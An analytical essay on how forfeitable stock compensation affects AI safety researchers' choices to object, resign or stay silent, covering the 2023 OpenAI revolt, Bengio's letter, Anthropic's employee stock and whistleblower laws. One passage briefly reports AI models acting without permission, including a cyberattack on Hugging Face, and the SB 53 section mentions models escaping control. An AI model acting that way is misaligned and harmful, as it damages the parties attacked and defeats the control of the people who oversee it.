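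An employee who resigns forfeits the same unvested stock whether they leave quietly or speak out, though speaking out may make it harder to find another job. Someone who leaves quietly can decide to speak later. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join the evaluation group METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he explains that he had meant to write about the decision at some point and did so in September because of Jacob Coxon's resignation.

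A researcher can object first and resign later if nothing changes. With two years of vesting left and a steady share price, waiting six months would reduce F from $2 million to $1.5 million. Waiting another six months would save a similar amount, so someone can keep postponing a resignation they sincerely intend.

### When stock encourages objections and when it encourages silence

Whether unvested stock leads people to object or to keep quiet depends on how much they would lose and how managers treat critics. Suppose a researcher would pay up to $300,000 to object from inside, because of the good they expect it to do, and up to $1.5 million to leave and speak. The net value of each choice is that amount minus the expected cost in lost stock, and staying silent has a value of zero.

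| Forfeiture cost | Stay and object | Leave and speak | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $300,000 | $1.5 million | Leave and speak |
| $1 million | $200,000 | $500,000 | Leave and speak |
| $2 million | $100,000 | −$500,000 | Stay and object |
| $4 million | −$100,000 | −$2.5 million | Stay silent |

The researcher leaves if the forfeiture cost is below about $1.3 million, objects from inside if it is between that and $3 million, and stays silent if it is higher. Some unvested stock therefore leads a person who would have left to stay and object, but a larger amount leads them to stay and say nothing.

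If the chance of dismissal were 25% instead of 10%, objecting would never be the best choice, whatever the forfeiture cost. With $2 million to forfeit, objecting would be worth −$200,000, so the researcher would say nothing. With these values, objecting can be the best choice only if the chance of dismissal is below 20% ($300,000 divided by $1.5 million). The dollar values are invented, and few people could put a price on their conscience, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures. A company can pay heavily in stock and still hear from worried staff if it tolerates criticism. If it fires critics, it will mostly hear nothing, and its managers may assume that staff agree with them.

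Unvested stock also makes a threat to resign less credible to managers. Suppose the researcher tells a manager they will leave unless the company shelves a model they consider dangerous. The company knows from its stock records what the researcher would forfeit, and it can estimate what they would earn elsewhere. At a forfeiture cost of $2 million, the researcher in the table would be bluffing, because leaving is worth only $1.5 million to them. The manager can't tell how strongly the researcher feels, but knows that most people stay when they have that much to lose.

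A threat to resign is easier to believe from someone who has an offer from another employer, plenty of money or little unvested stock. But an outside offer can make the threat look like a negotiation over pay, and the company may respond with a retention grant instead of changing its policy.

A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than 500, so the risk to each employee falls as more threaten to leave together. Losing the whole group would also do the company far more damage. But each person would still forfeit their unvested stock and may doubt that the others will leave. At OpenAI in 2023, a rival employer's offer reduced this problem for almost everyone.

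### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

The revolt centred on a letter to the board on November 20. Employees wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated Altman and Greg Brockman. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had quit after Altman's dismissal. About 500 employees had signed by that morning, and the total eventually passed 700 out of roughly 770. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed.

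Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had already announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group. The letter said Microsoft had promised positions there to all OpenAI employees. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, then posted publicly that the employees would have roles matching their compensation.

Staff also had a stock sale to protect. Before the dismissal, OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy employees' units at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. The crisis put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead in early 2024, after Altman returned.

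Suppose an employee had $1 million of vested units and $2 million of unvested units at the sale price, and expected both to lose three-quarters of their value if Altman stayed away. The unvested units would then be worth $500,000. If Microsoft replaced the full $2 million, an employee who moved there would forfeit $500,000 and receive $2 million, a gain of $1.5 million. The vested units would still lose $750,000 whether the employee stayed or left. Only Altman's return could prevent that loss and save the chance to sell at the higher price.

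Both kinds of stock therefore gave employees a reason to sign. Microsoft's offer made the threat much cheaper to carry out, and if the threat succeeded, it would protect the value of the stock they already owned. The offer may have been less generous than in this example, since Scott's promise could have covered future pay without replacing all the gains on old units. But staying would also have put those gains at risk, because most of the company's researchers were about to leave.

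Signing also carried little risk, because the letter committed nobody to resign and the board couldn't realistically dismiss 700 people for supporting it. Once most colleagues had signed, refusing might have been harder to explain than signing. Fewer people would therefore probably have moved to Microsoft than signed the letter. But the directors couldn't know how many would leave, and losing even a third of the staff could have crippled the company.

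The staff letter also alleged that the board had told executives that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". In Hirschman's account, a threat to leave works because managers want to keep their members, so the staff's threat should have had little effect on directors willing to lose the company. One plausible reason the directors gave way is that the staff would have continued building AI at Microsoft, where OpenAI's board would have had no say over the work.

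A group threatening to resign over safety would usually be in a much weaker position than the OpenAI employees who revolted in 2023, who demanded something they expected to raise the value of their stock. Employees who want their company to cancel its most profitable model would lose money if they left, and might lose money even if the company agreed. A rival's job offer helps only those prepared to build similar models elsewhere. So although the OpenAI revolt is good evidence that staff can overpower a board, it is weak evidence that they could do so to make their company more cautious.

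In July 2026, employees tried to influence AI companies without a mass resignation. More than 1,300 people at leading companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools that would let people deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated cases in which their models had acted without permission, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the growing concern, but the attack also gave the companies a reason to pause.

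Any effect was also limited. OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. There may be another limit on what staff can achieve at a single company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

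### Bengio's call to leave

Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, concluded that safety-minded employees should leave. In October 2026 he addressed an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argued that safety efforts at these companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they sometimes conflict with releasing the next model. He rejected the argument that each company must get ahead because its rivals would behave worse, and he didn't expect governments to regulate the industry in time.

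Bengio accepted that people have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He asked them to consider honestly whether their work might be helping push humanity "towards the brink". He admitted that he had once dismissed such fears by "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could continue research he loved. Unvested stock gives researchers another motive to believe that staying is right.

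The letter also quotes Coxon describing colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible. These people don't fit neatly into Hirschman's terms. They haven't left, and they may be doing useful safety research, but they have given up on changing the company's course. If Coxon's description is accurate, they aren't using much of the influence that staying is supposed to preserve.

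Bengio has an interest in the outcome, because he would like some of these people to work with him. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he wrote that organisations like it lack time and people. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and an alternative employer makes it more practical by letting researchers who leave continue technical work.

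But moving to a nonprofit is expensive. For the researcher in the $2 million example, taking a charity job instead raised the cost to $3.4 million. Following Bengio's advice therefore costs least for people who have already vested and sold most of their stock, and for recent hires whose grants haven't gained much value.

### The case for staying

Two Anthropic researchers had warned the public a month earlier without resigning. Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead, told Coxon that he was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on the oversight of AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He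 also wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

Marks and Hubinger knew the current research, so they could say this with an authority that former employees gradually lose. Nobody could dismiss them as bitter about having left, either. Their posts also supported Coxon's most surprising claim, that people building the technology fear it. If every worried researcher at Anthropic had already resigned, nobody there could have confirmed it.

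There is no report that Anthropic punished either of them, but two cases are too few to judge the risk to others. Even if the chance of dismissal were 30%, two people would both keep their jobs about half the time. The two at Anthropic also held senior positions, and their warnings were fairly close to the company's official view. Benton points out that Anthropic's chief executive has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A junior engineer who attacked a particular product launch, or published internal documents to support the attack, would be taking a greater risk.

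Many employees also worry about who would replace them. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take over, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. How strong a reason this is to stay depends on the job. When a good safety researcher leaves, the company loses the difference between their work and their replacement's, plus whatever goes undone while the post is empty. If the replacement is nearly as good, leaving does little damage to safety. But a researcher who makes models more powerful also barely slows the company by leaving if their replacement is nearly as good.

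The argument for staying is therefore strongest for people whose safety work few others could or would do. It is weak for someone whose main job is to make models more capable. They can't claim that a less scrupulous replacement would do much more harm, unless they are using the position to change how the company behaves.

Hirschman was suspicious of dissenters who always find a reason to stay. He discussed officials in President Lyndon Johnson's administration who opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign and denounce it. They could tell themselves that things would be worse without them, but their colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them. Johnson reportedly greeted one adviser, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The administration could listen to such people, feel that it had considered both sides, and continue as before.

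Anthropic could use its internal critics in the same way, as evidence that it takes safety seriously while it trains the next model. Unlike Johnson's advisers, however, Marks and Hubinger objected in public. Journalists, legislators and other researchers can act on a public warning even if the company ignores it. A researcher who objects only in private achieves less by staying, and should worry if managers have become comfortable hearing the objections.

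### Who remains if the worried leave

If many people followed Bengio's advice, the companies could end up with fewer internal critics, as the railways did. Suppose 40 people in a 100-person safety department are worried enough to object to a dangerous decision. If 20 of them resign and the company hires 20 replacements, two of whom are equally worried, the number of likely objectors falls from 40 to 22.

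Unvested stock affects which 20 leave. Those with the strongest objections or the least to lose go first, while people with moderate worries and large grants remain. Stock pay may therefore help keep people who can object from inside, because some of the moderately worried would have left without it. But it also makes it harder for them to back their objections with a threat to resign, and if managers punish critics, it gives them a reason to stay silent.

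People who leave can also make those who stay more effective. Coxon's resignation led Hubinger and Marks to post, and Benton to publish his explanation sooner than he had planned. Hirschman found a similar effect in East Germany in 1989, where the flight of thousands of people encouraged others to stay and protest. His 1970 book had mostly treated exit as weakening voice, but a visible departure can also show worried people that others share their fears.

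Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he would probably have had little influence if he had stayed. Hubinger led a major part of the company's safety research and could confirm Coxon's claim from inside. Coxon's choice to leave and Hubinger's choice to stay both seem reasonable given their positions. Some people leaving publicly while others stay and object openly would probably achieve more than everyone leaving or everyone staying.

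Stock pay makes it hard to get a mix of employees resigning in protest and others objecting from inside. Those who leave bear almost all of the financial cost, while the stock of the colleagues they encourage to speak up keeps vesting. Each worried employee can therefore agree that someone should resign and hope someone else does. Bengio's appeal only partly addressed this problem, by offering people a reason to leave and somewhere to work.

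### Anthropic's voting stock for employees

Anthropic has given its employees a formal voice through Class E stock. According to its amended registration document, the stock goes to employees other than the co-founders, carries votes only on "certain limited matters", and has no economic rights. Losing it would therefore not add to the financial cost of resigning.

The known use of an employee vote concerns Anthropic's seven-seat board. Shareholders elect three members in a general vote, which the founders control through a single special share carrying 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, appoints the other four, though one of those appointments needs extra approval (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

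Employees may have the final say over that one seat. According to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites TechCrunch, when the trust chooses the director for the seat or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the decision to an employee vote. Nothing in the article suggests that employees can call such a vote themselves or vote on whether to release a model.

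The seat could still matter, because the trust has a majority of one. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A worried researcher might use the vote to support a cautious director. If Anthropic keeps the ballot secret, managers couldn't punish anyone for how they voted, so voting would carry almost none of the risk of objecting openly.

Employees might also use their vote against caution. They hold billions of dollars of stock, much of it unvested, while the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the outcome. Suppose the trust wanted a director who favoured stopping work on a very profitable model, the committee refused, and the share price was falling. Employees would then be voting on their own wealth as well as on safety. OpenAI's staff faced a comparable choice in 2023 and overwhelmingly sided against the board.

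Employees presumably lose the vote when they leave, since Anthropic issues the stock to employees and the final decision is theirs. They keep any vested ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each on general matters. But all Class A shares together have only 49.9% of that vote, so even if every former employee and outside investor agreed, they couldn't outvote the founders if the founders were united.

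Ordinary shares could become more influential later. If most of the founders can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, and it disappears if the group that holds it includes fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Former employees who had kept their stock could then help choose three directors, but they still could not take part in an employee vote on the trust's seat. Anyone who resigned before that ballot over a disputed appointment to the seat would therefore probably lose their vote and make it easier for the side they opposed to win.

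## Proposals to lower the cost of resigning in protest

Existing measures mostly protect stock that employees have already earned, or help with the legal bills of people who speak out. They do little about the unvested stock that people forfeit by resigning. Compensating people who resign in protest for that loss is still only an idea.

### Changes to vesting and stock sales

Frequent vesting lets people who resign keep the stock for the months they have already worked. OpenAI abolished its vesting cliff, which lets new staff do this. If Jacob Coxon's Anthropic grant had vested monthly over four years with no cliff, he would have kept a twelfth of it for his four months' work.

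Equal access to stock sales would help people who own stock but can't sell it. When holders offer more stock than investors want, OpenAI could cut every seller's amount by the same proportion instead of giving current staff priority. In the December 2024 sale, holders had up to $2 billion of stock to offer and SoftBank would buy $1.6 billion, so everyone could have sold at least 80% of what they offered. A former employee with $10 million of stock would have been sure of selling $8 million instead of $2 million.

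Writing equal access to tender offers into grant agreements would make it harder for a company to withdraw that access. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) warns that control over tender offers gives AI companies "enormous leverage", which they can use to make employees sign broad confidentiality agreements.

### The "Right to Warn" principles

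The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 asked AI companies to leave critics' vested stock alone. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, including Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Jacob Hilton. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter set out four principles for companies to adopt:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
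- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI threatened people who refused to sign its exit papers with cancellation of their vested units and exclusion from tender offers. The first principle would have ruled out both threats, but none of the four principles would let someone who resigns keep unvested stock.

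OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". Her statement did not commit OpenAI to the principles, and Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the fourth principle. He thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, which could be dangerous, and that product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. This is a serious worry for anyone trying to influence a company from inside, but it doesn't apply to the promise about vested stock.

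Anthropic promised in October 2024 not to use non-disparagement terms that discourage safety warnings, which nearly meets part of the first principle. AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* credits the letter, together with Kokotajlo's disclosure and an SEC complaint, with ending such agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI had dropped its clause twelve days before the letter appeared, so the earlier publicity was probably the main reason OpenAI did so.

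### Early vesting for a resignation over safety

A company could agree in advance that some unvested stock will vest immediately if an employee resigns over safety. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) proposes early vesting as a remedy for whistleblowers who have suffered retaliation, partly because it would encourage people to report violations of the law. An employee who resigns before suffering any retaliation would not benefit from this remedy.

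Many executives have contracts that let them resign for "good reason", such as a pay cut or forced relocation, and still collect severance, which may include early vesting. The executive typically has to give written notice and allow the company about 30 days to fix the problem. An AI company could offer researchers the same kind of contract and add safety grounds to the list of good reasons.

How much stock should vest early depends partly on where people go after they resign. The researcher halfway through the $2 million example grant has 20,000 unvested shares, now worth $150 each. The table shows how much leaving for another AI company or for a charity would cost this researcher over two years.

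| Stock that vests early | Cost of moving to another AI company | Cost of moving to a charity |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million | $3.4 million |
| Six months' worth | $1.25 million | $2.65 million |
| All of it | −$1 million (a gain) | $400,000 |

If all the stock vested early, the researcher would be $1 million better off joining a rival than staying, so anyone with an outside offer would have a strong reason to claim a safety objection. If only six months' worth vested early, changing companies would still cost the researcher $1.25 million, but people who had already decided to leave could collect $750,000 by falsely claiming a safety objection.

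A company that offers early vesting to employees who resign in protest could deter some false claims of protest by requiring a public explanation. Someone about to join Meta, for example, might hesitate to publish an essay condemning the race to build powerful AI. The company could also refuse early vesting to people who join a competitor, but California generally voids agreements not to compete, and its courts might reject that condition too.

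Someone also has to decide whether each claim is genuine. The company would be a poor judge, because it saves money by refusing claims and may resent the criticism. An independent arbitrator would be fairer but would still have to assess a stranger's motives, usually with little evidence.

The contract might allow early vesting after particular events, such as the company weakening its published safety policy or releasing a model without a test it had promised. An arbitrator could more easily decide whether one of these events had happened. This rule would exclude people like Coxon, who hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but expected competition to make it do so. It would also give companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

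Another approach is to pay everyone who leaves, so that nobody has to judge whose objections are sincere. Suppose 100 people in the researcher's position leave a company each year, ten of them over safety. Giving all 100 six months of early vesting would cost $75 million in stock, or $7.5 million for each protest resignation. If the company could identify the ten sincere objectors and pay only them, it would spend $7.5 million in total.

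Companies also have a legitimate need to keep staff. If 500 researchers each left with $2 million of stock that vested early, the bill would be $1 billion, only about 0.1% of Anthropic's value at its offering. But losing 500 researchers at once could do far more damage than issuing the shares. Managers would have reason to fear a clause that made such a walkout affordable, though worried employees might want one for that reason. A cap on the amount of early vesting seems the most realistic compromise, because it would help individuals without making it free for a whole department to leave.

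### The case for compensating Kokotajlo

Outside donors could repay lost stock without a company's consent. In the 2024 LessWrong discussion, simeon_c suggested that people who fund AI safety work should give Kokotajlo money or some social reward for refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. simeon_c thought full repayment might be "a bit too much", but that even partial repayment would reward his refusal and encourage later employees to do the same. Someone in the discussion considered raising a substantial fraction of the loss to set a precedent.

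Another participant asked whether the sacrifice had been worth it, assuming Kokotajlo would otherwise have given the money to good causes. Someone replied that people bound by a non-disparagement agreement with a leading AI company should probably not hold leadership positions in AI safety. Kokotajlo had a good chance of holding one, so on this view his independence was worth more than the donations. The proposal to compensate people like him doesn't depend on that judgement, because future employees might be less willing to give up so much, and their freedom to speak could still be valuable.

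The main counterproposal was to fund legal action against OpenAI. Its author thought the company would probably lose if it tried to take vested stock from people who refused to sign. A court ruling would reassure every former employee, including those who would never hear about a compensation fund. Suing would also avoid rewarding OpenAI, which under a compensation fund would keep the stock while donors covered the loss. Another respondent agreed that a legal defence was a slightly better use of money but guessed that both were worth funding.

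The legal route was the better one for vested stock. AIWI puts the usual legal fees in a retaliation case at $20,000 to $200,000, so the roughly $1.7 million value of Kokotajlo's vested units could have paid for between eight and 85 cases. A single victory might have protected hundreds of people. Publicity made OpenAI back down before anyone had to win in court.

A lawsuit can't do the same for unvested stock, because a company is normally entitled to keep it when someone resigns. Only a new contract or someone else's money can replace it. A fund that repaid $2 million each to ten people a year would need $20 million a year. It could help more people by making up only for the lower salary at a charity. The researcher in the example would need $400,000 over two years, so the $2 million needed to fully compensate one person could support five.

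### Repayment and sincerity

Repaying people for the stock they forfeit makes their resignations weaker evidence of sincerity. In the earlier invented example, giving up stock multiplied the odds that a critic was sincere by 12. Suppose a fund promised full repayment, and 95% of sincere critics and 60% of insincere ones then resigned. Resigning would multiply the odds by only 1.6, raising a 50% chance of sincerity to 61%.

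If resigning cost less, the public would learn less about each critic's motives but would hear from many more sincere critics. This could be a good tradeoff if the critics bring documents or first-hand accounts that others can check, but it is a worse one if they can only express alarm.

Repaying someone who didn't expect it doesn't make their sacrifice less convincing. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement before anyone suggested repaying him. But a precedent encourages later employees only if they expect to be repaid too, which makes their sacrifice less convincing. A fund could reduce this problem by repaying only part of the loss and checking applicants' claims before paying.

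### Funds for legal fees and living costs

In November 2025, AIWI listed three organisations offering free legal advice and financial help to AI whistleblowers:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) specialises in AI safety cases and pays only legal expenses, for legal matters in the United States. Whistleblowers' relatives and journalists who support them can also apply.
- Psst.org can also pay for living costs during legal proceedings, mental health care, security and finding new work. It offers only limited funding for outside lawyers.
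- The Signals Network covers a similar range, including outside lawyers, and helps whistleblowers from other industries too.

None of the three organisations lists lost stock among the expenses it covers, and AIWI notes that long-term living costs are also typically excluded. Each organisation decides case by case, so someone who resigns in protest and needs a lawyer might qualify. They are most useful to someone considering speaking out, because all three offer advice before a disclosure and allow an anonymous first consultation.

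Psst.org also matches workers who have similar concerns so that they can disclose them together. This could help when each employee is waiting for someone else to act.

It is unclear whether LASST is still active. The lawyer Tyler Whitmer founded it in 2024, according to AIWI's *LASST*, which still listed the fund in July 2026. But Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked it as inactive in April 2026. AIWI is probably the better source because it works directly with whistleblowers, but it would be safer for anyone relying on the fund to contact it before resigning.

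### Saving, selling early and giving stock away

Employees can make a resignation easier to afford without waiting for their company or Congress to act. Someone who already lives on what a charity would pay can take a job at one without cutting their spending. If they sell some vested stock at each tender offer, they will also have cash that doesn't depend on the company's future or on its permission to sell. Those who can take a retention award in either cash or stock, as OpenAI's staff could in August 2025, can choose cash.

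None of this reduces what an employee forfeits by resigning. The researcher in the example still loses $3.4 million by moving to a charity, but with $1 million in the bank they can pay their rent afterwards. Employees who sell early also miss later gains if the stock keeps rising, as OpenAI's did after the December 2024 sale. An employee might reasonably accept that risk to keep the option of resigning.

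Pledging stock to charity can make resigning easier or harder, depending on the researcher's motives. Suppose a researcher has promised to give away 80% of their stock as it vests, and would forfeit $3 million by resigning. Resigning would cost the researcher $600,000 and the charities $2.4 million. The pledge makes leaving easier for someone mainly concerned about their own finances, but it may make leaving harder for someone who wants to do as much good as possible, because staying would fund $2.4 million of charitable work, perhaps including AI safety research.

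Giving away stock that has already vested doesn't create this difficulty. It removes a critic's financial interest in the company, which makes their statements easier to trust, but it uses up savings the critic might need after leaving.

Savings are less help to employees whose right to live in the country depends on their job. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common American work visa, usually has up to 60 days after leaving a job to find a new sponsor or change immigration status. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect whistleblowers whose employers withdraw visa sponsorship in retaliation, but that wouldn't help someone who resigns.

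### California's SB 53

Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation, so they don't cover stock that someone forfeits by resigning voluntarily. A resignation can count as a dismissal if the employer made working conditions intolerable, for example by taking away all of a researcher's work after they reported a danger. A researcher who resigns over the company's plans can't claim to have been dismissed, however strongly they object to them.

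California's SB 53 protects employees who manage serious AI risks when they report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because the harm from a new technology is hard to calculate in advance. The danger must also involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a model escaping control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, so a cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count.

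Any employee can report a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer misleading the public about catastrophic risks or failing to follow its published safety framework. Large developers must also give employees who manage serious risks an anonymous internal way to report concerns. They must send the employee monthly updates on the report and inform directors every quarter. An employee who can object anonymously runs less risk of dismissal, and their stock continues to vest while they stay.

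Two remedies in SB 53 could protect employees' stock, although the law does not mention stock. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) concludes that employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer, which could include lost stock. According to the text published by FindLaw, a court must also grant appropriate temporary relief before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. If a judge ordered the company to reinstate a dismissed researcher during the case, the researcher's stock would presumably continue to vest.

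The fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, which is about a week's vesting on the $2 million example grant.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would bar retaliation in the terms of "employment or post-employment". A company might break the law if it cancelled a former employee's vested stock, or barred them from a tender offer, because they had given information to Congress. This protection would be more useful to someone who resigns in protest than anything in SB 53, though it wouldn't restore the unvested stock they forfeited by leaving.

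The bill was still awaiting action by a Senate committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. The proposal had not become law when they wrote in August.

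The bill covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger involves no illegal conduct. It is broader than SB 53 because it sets no minimum number of deaths. Gitau and colleagues want to remove the "appropriately respond" wording, because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however inadequate.

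The bill would give a successful whistleblower their job back, twice the back pay owed with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably allows back pay to include unvested stock, but they describe the case law as thin and contested, and note that the court in *Shah v. Skillz* held that stock options are not wages.

Whether double back pay includes unvested stock could change an award by millions of dollars. Suppose a company illegally dismisses the researcher with a $360,000 salary and $3 million of stock vesting over the next two years. The researcher finds no other work and wins the case after two years, having lost $3.72 million. Double back pay based on salary alone would be $1.44 million before interest, less than half the loss. If it included the stock, it would be $7.44 million. Other compensation might make up the difference if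 the stock were excluded, but the researcher couldn't count on it when deciding whether to report.

Gitau and colleagues propose adding "equity or equity-like compensation" to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues propose another sentence that would make it unlawful retaliation to take back an employee's stock. Both groups also want to ban agreements that discourage reporting, because employees may obey an agreement without knowing that a court wouldn't enforce it.

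Whistleblowers also have to show why the company acted against them. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denied. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the company proves otherwise.

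### European rules and the limits of all three laws

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas. The EU's AI Act extended this protection to people who report breaches of the act from August 2026. The directive generally does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no rule, but the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. Member states must provide full compensation for retaliation, though national courts would have to decide how to value unvested stock.

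| Law | Stock forfeited by freely resigning | Dangers that break no law | Unvested stock lost through retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Not restored | Only catastrophic risks, reported by certain employees | Possibly recoverable as damages, or protected by a court order |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law by August 2026) | Not restored | Substantial and specific dangers that a company failed to address appropriately | Possibly recoverable, but the text doesn't mention stock |
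| EU directive and AI Act (in force) | Not restored | Generally not covered, though failing to reduce a systemic risk may break the law | Full compensation, with the details left to national law |

The European directive protects some statements to the public, including warnings of imminent danger to the public interest. The two American measures protect reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, so they would not cover a post on X like Coxon's.

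These laws lower the expected cost of objecting from inside a company, but not the cost of resigning. Suppose an employee who reports a danger has a 10% chance of being dismissed and losing $2 million. Reporting would then cost $200,000 on average, or $100,000 if the law gave dismissed employees an even chance of recovering everything they lost. Resigning would still cost $2 million. An undecided researcher therefore has a financial reason to report the danger to a legally protected recipient first and resign only if nothing changes.
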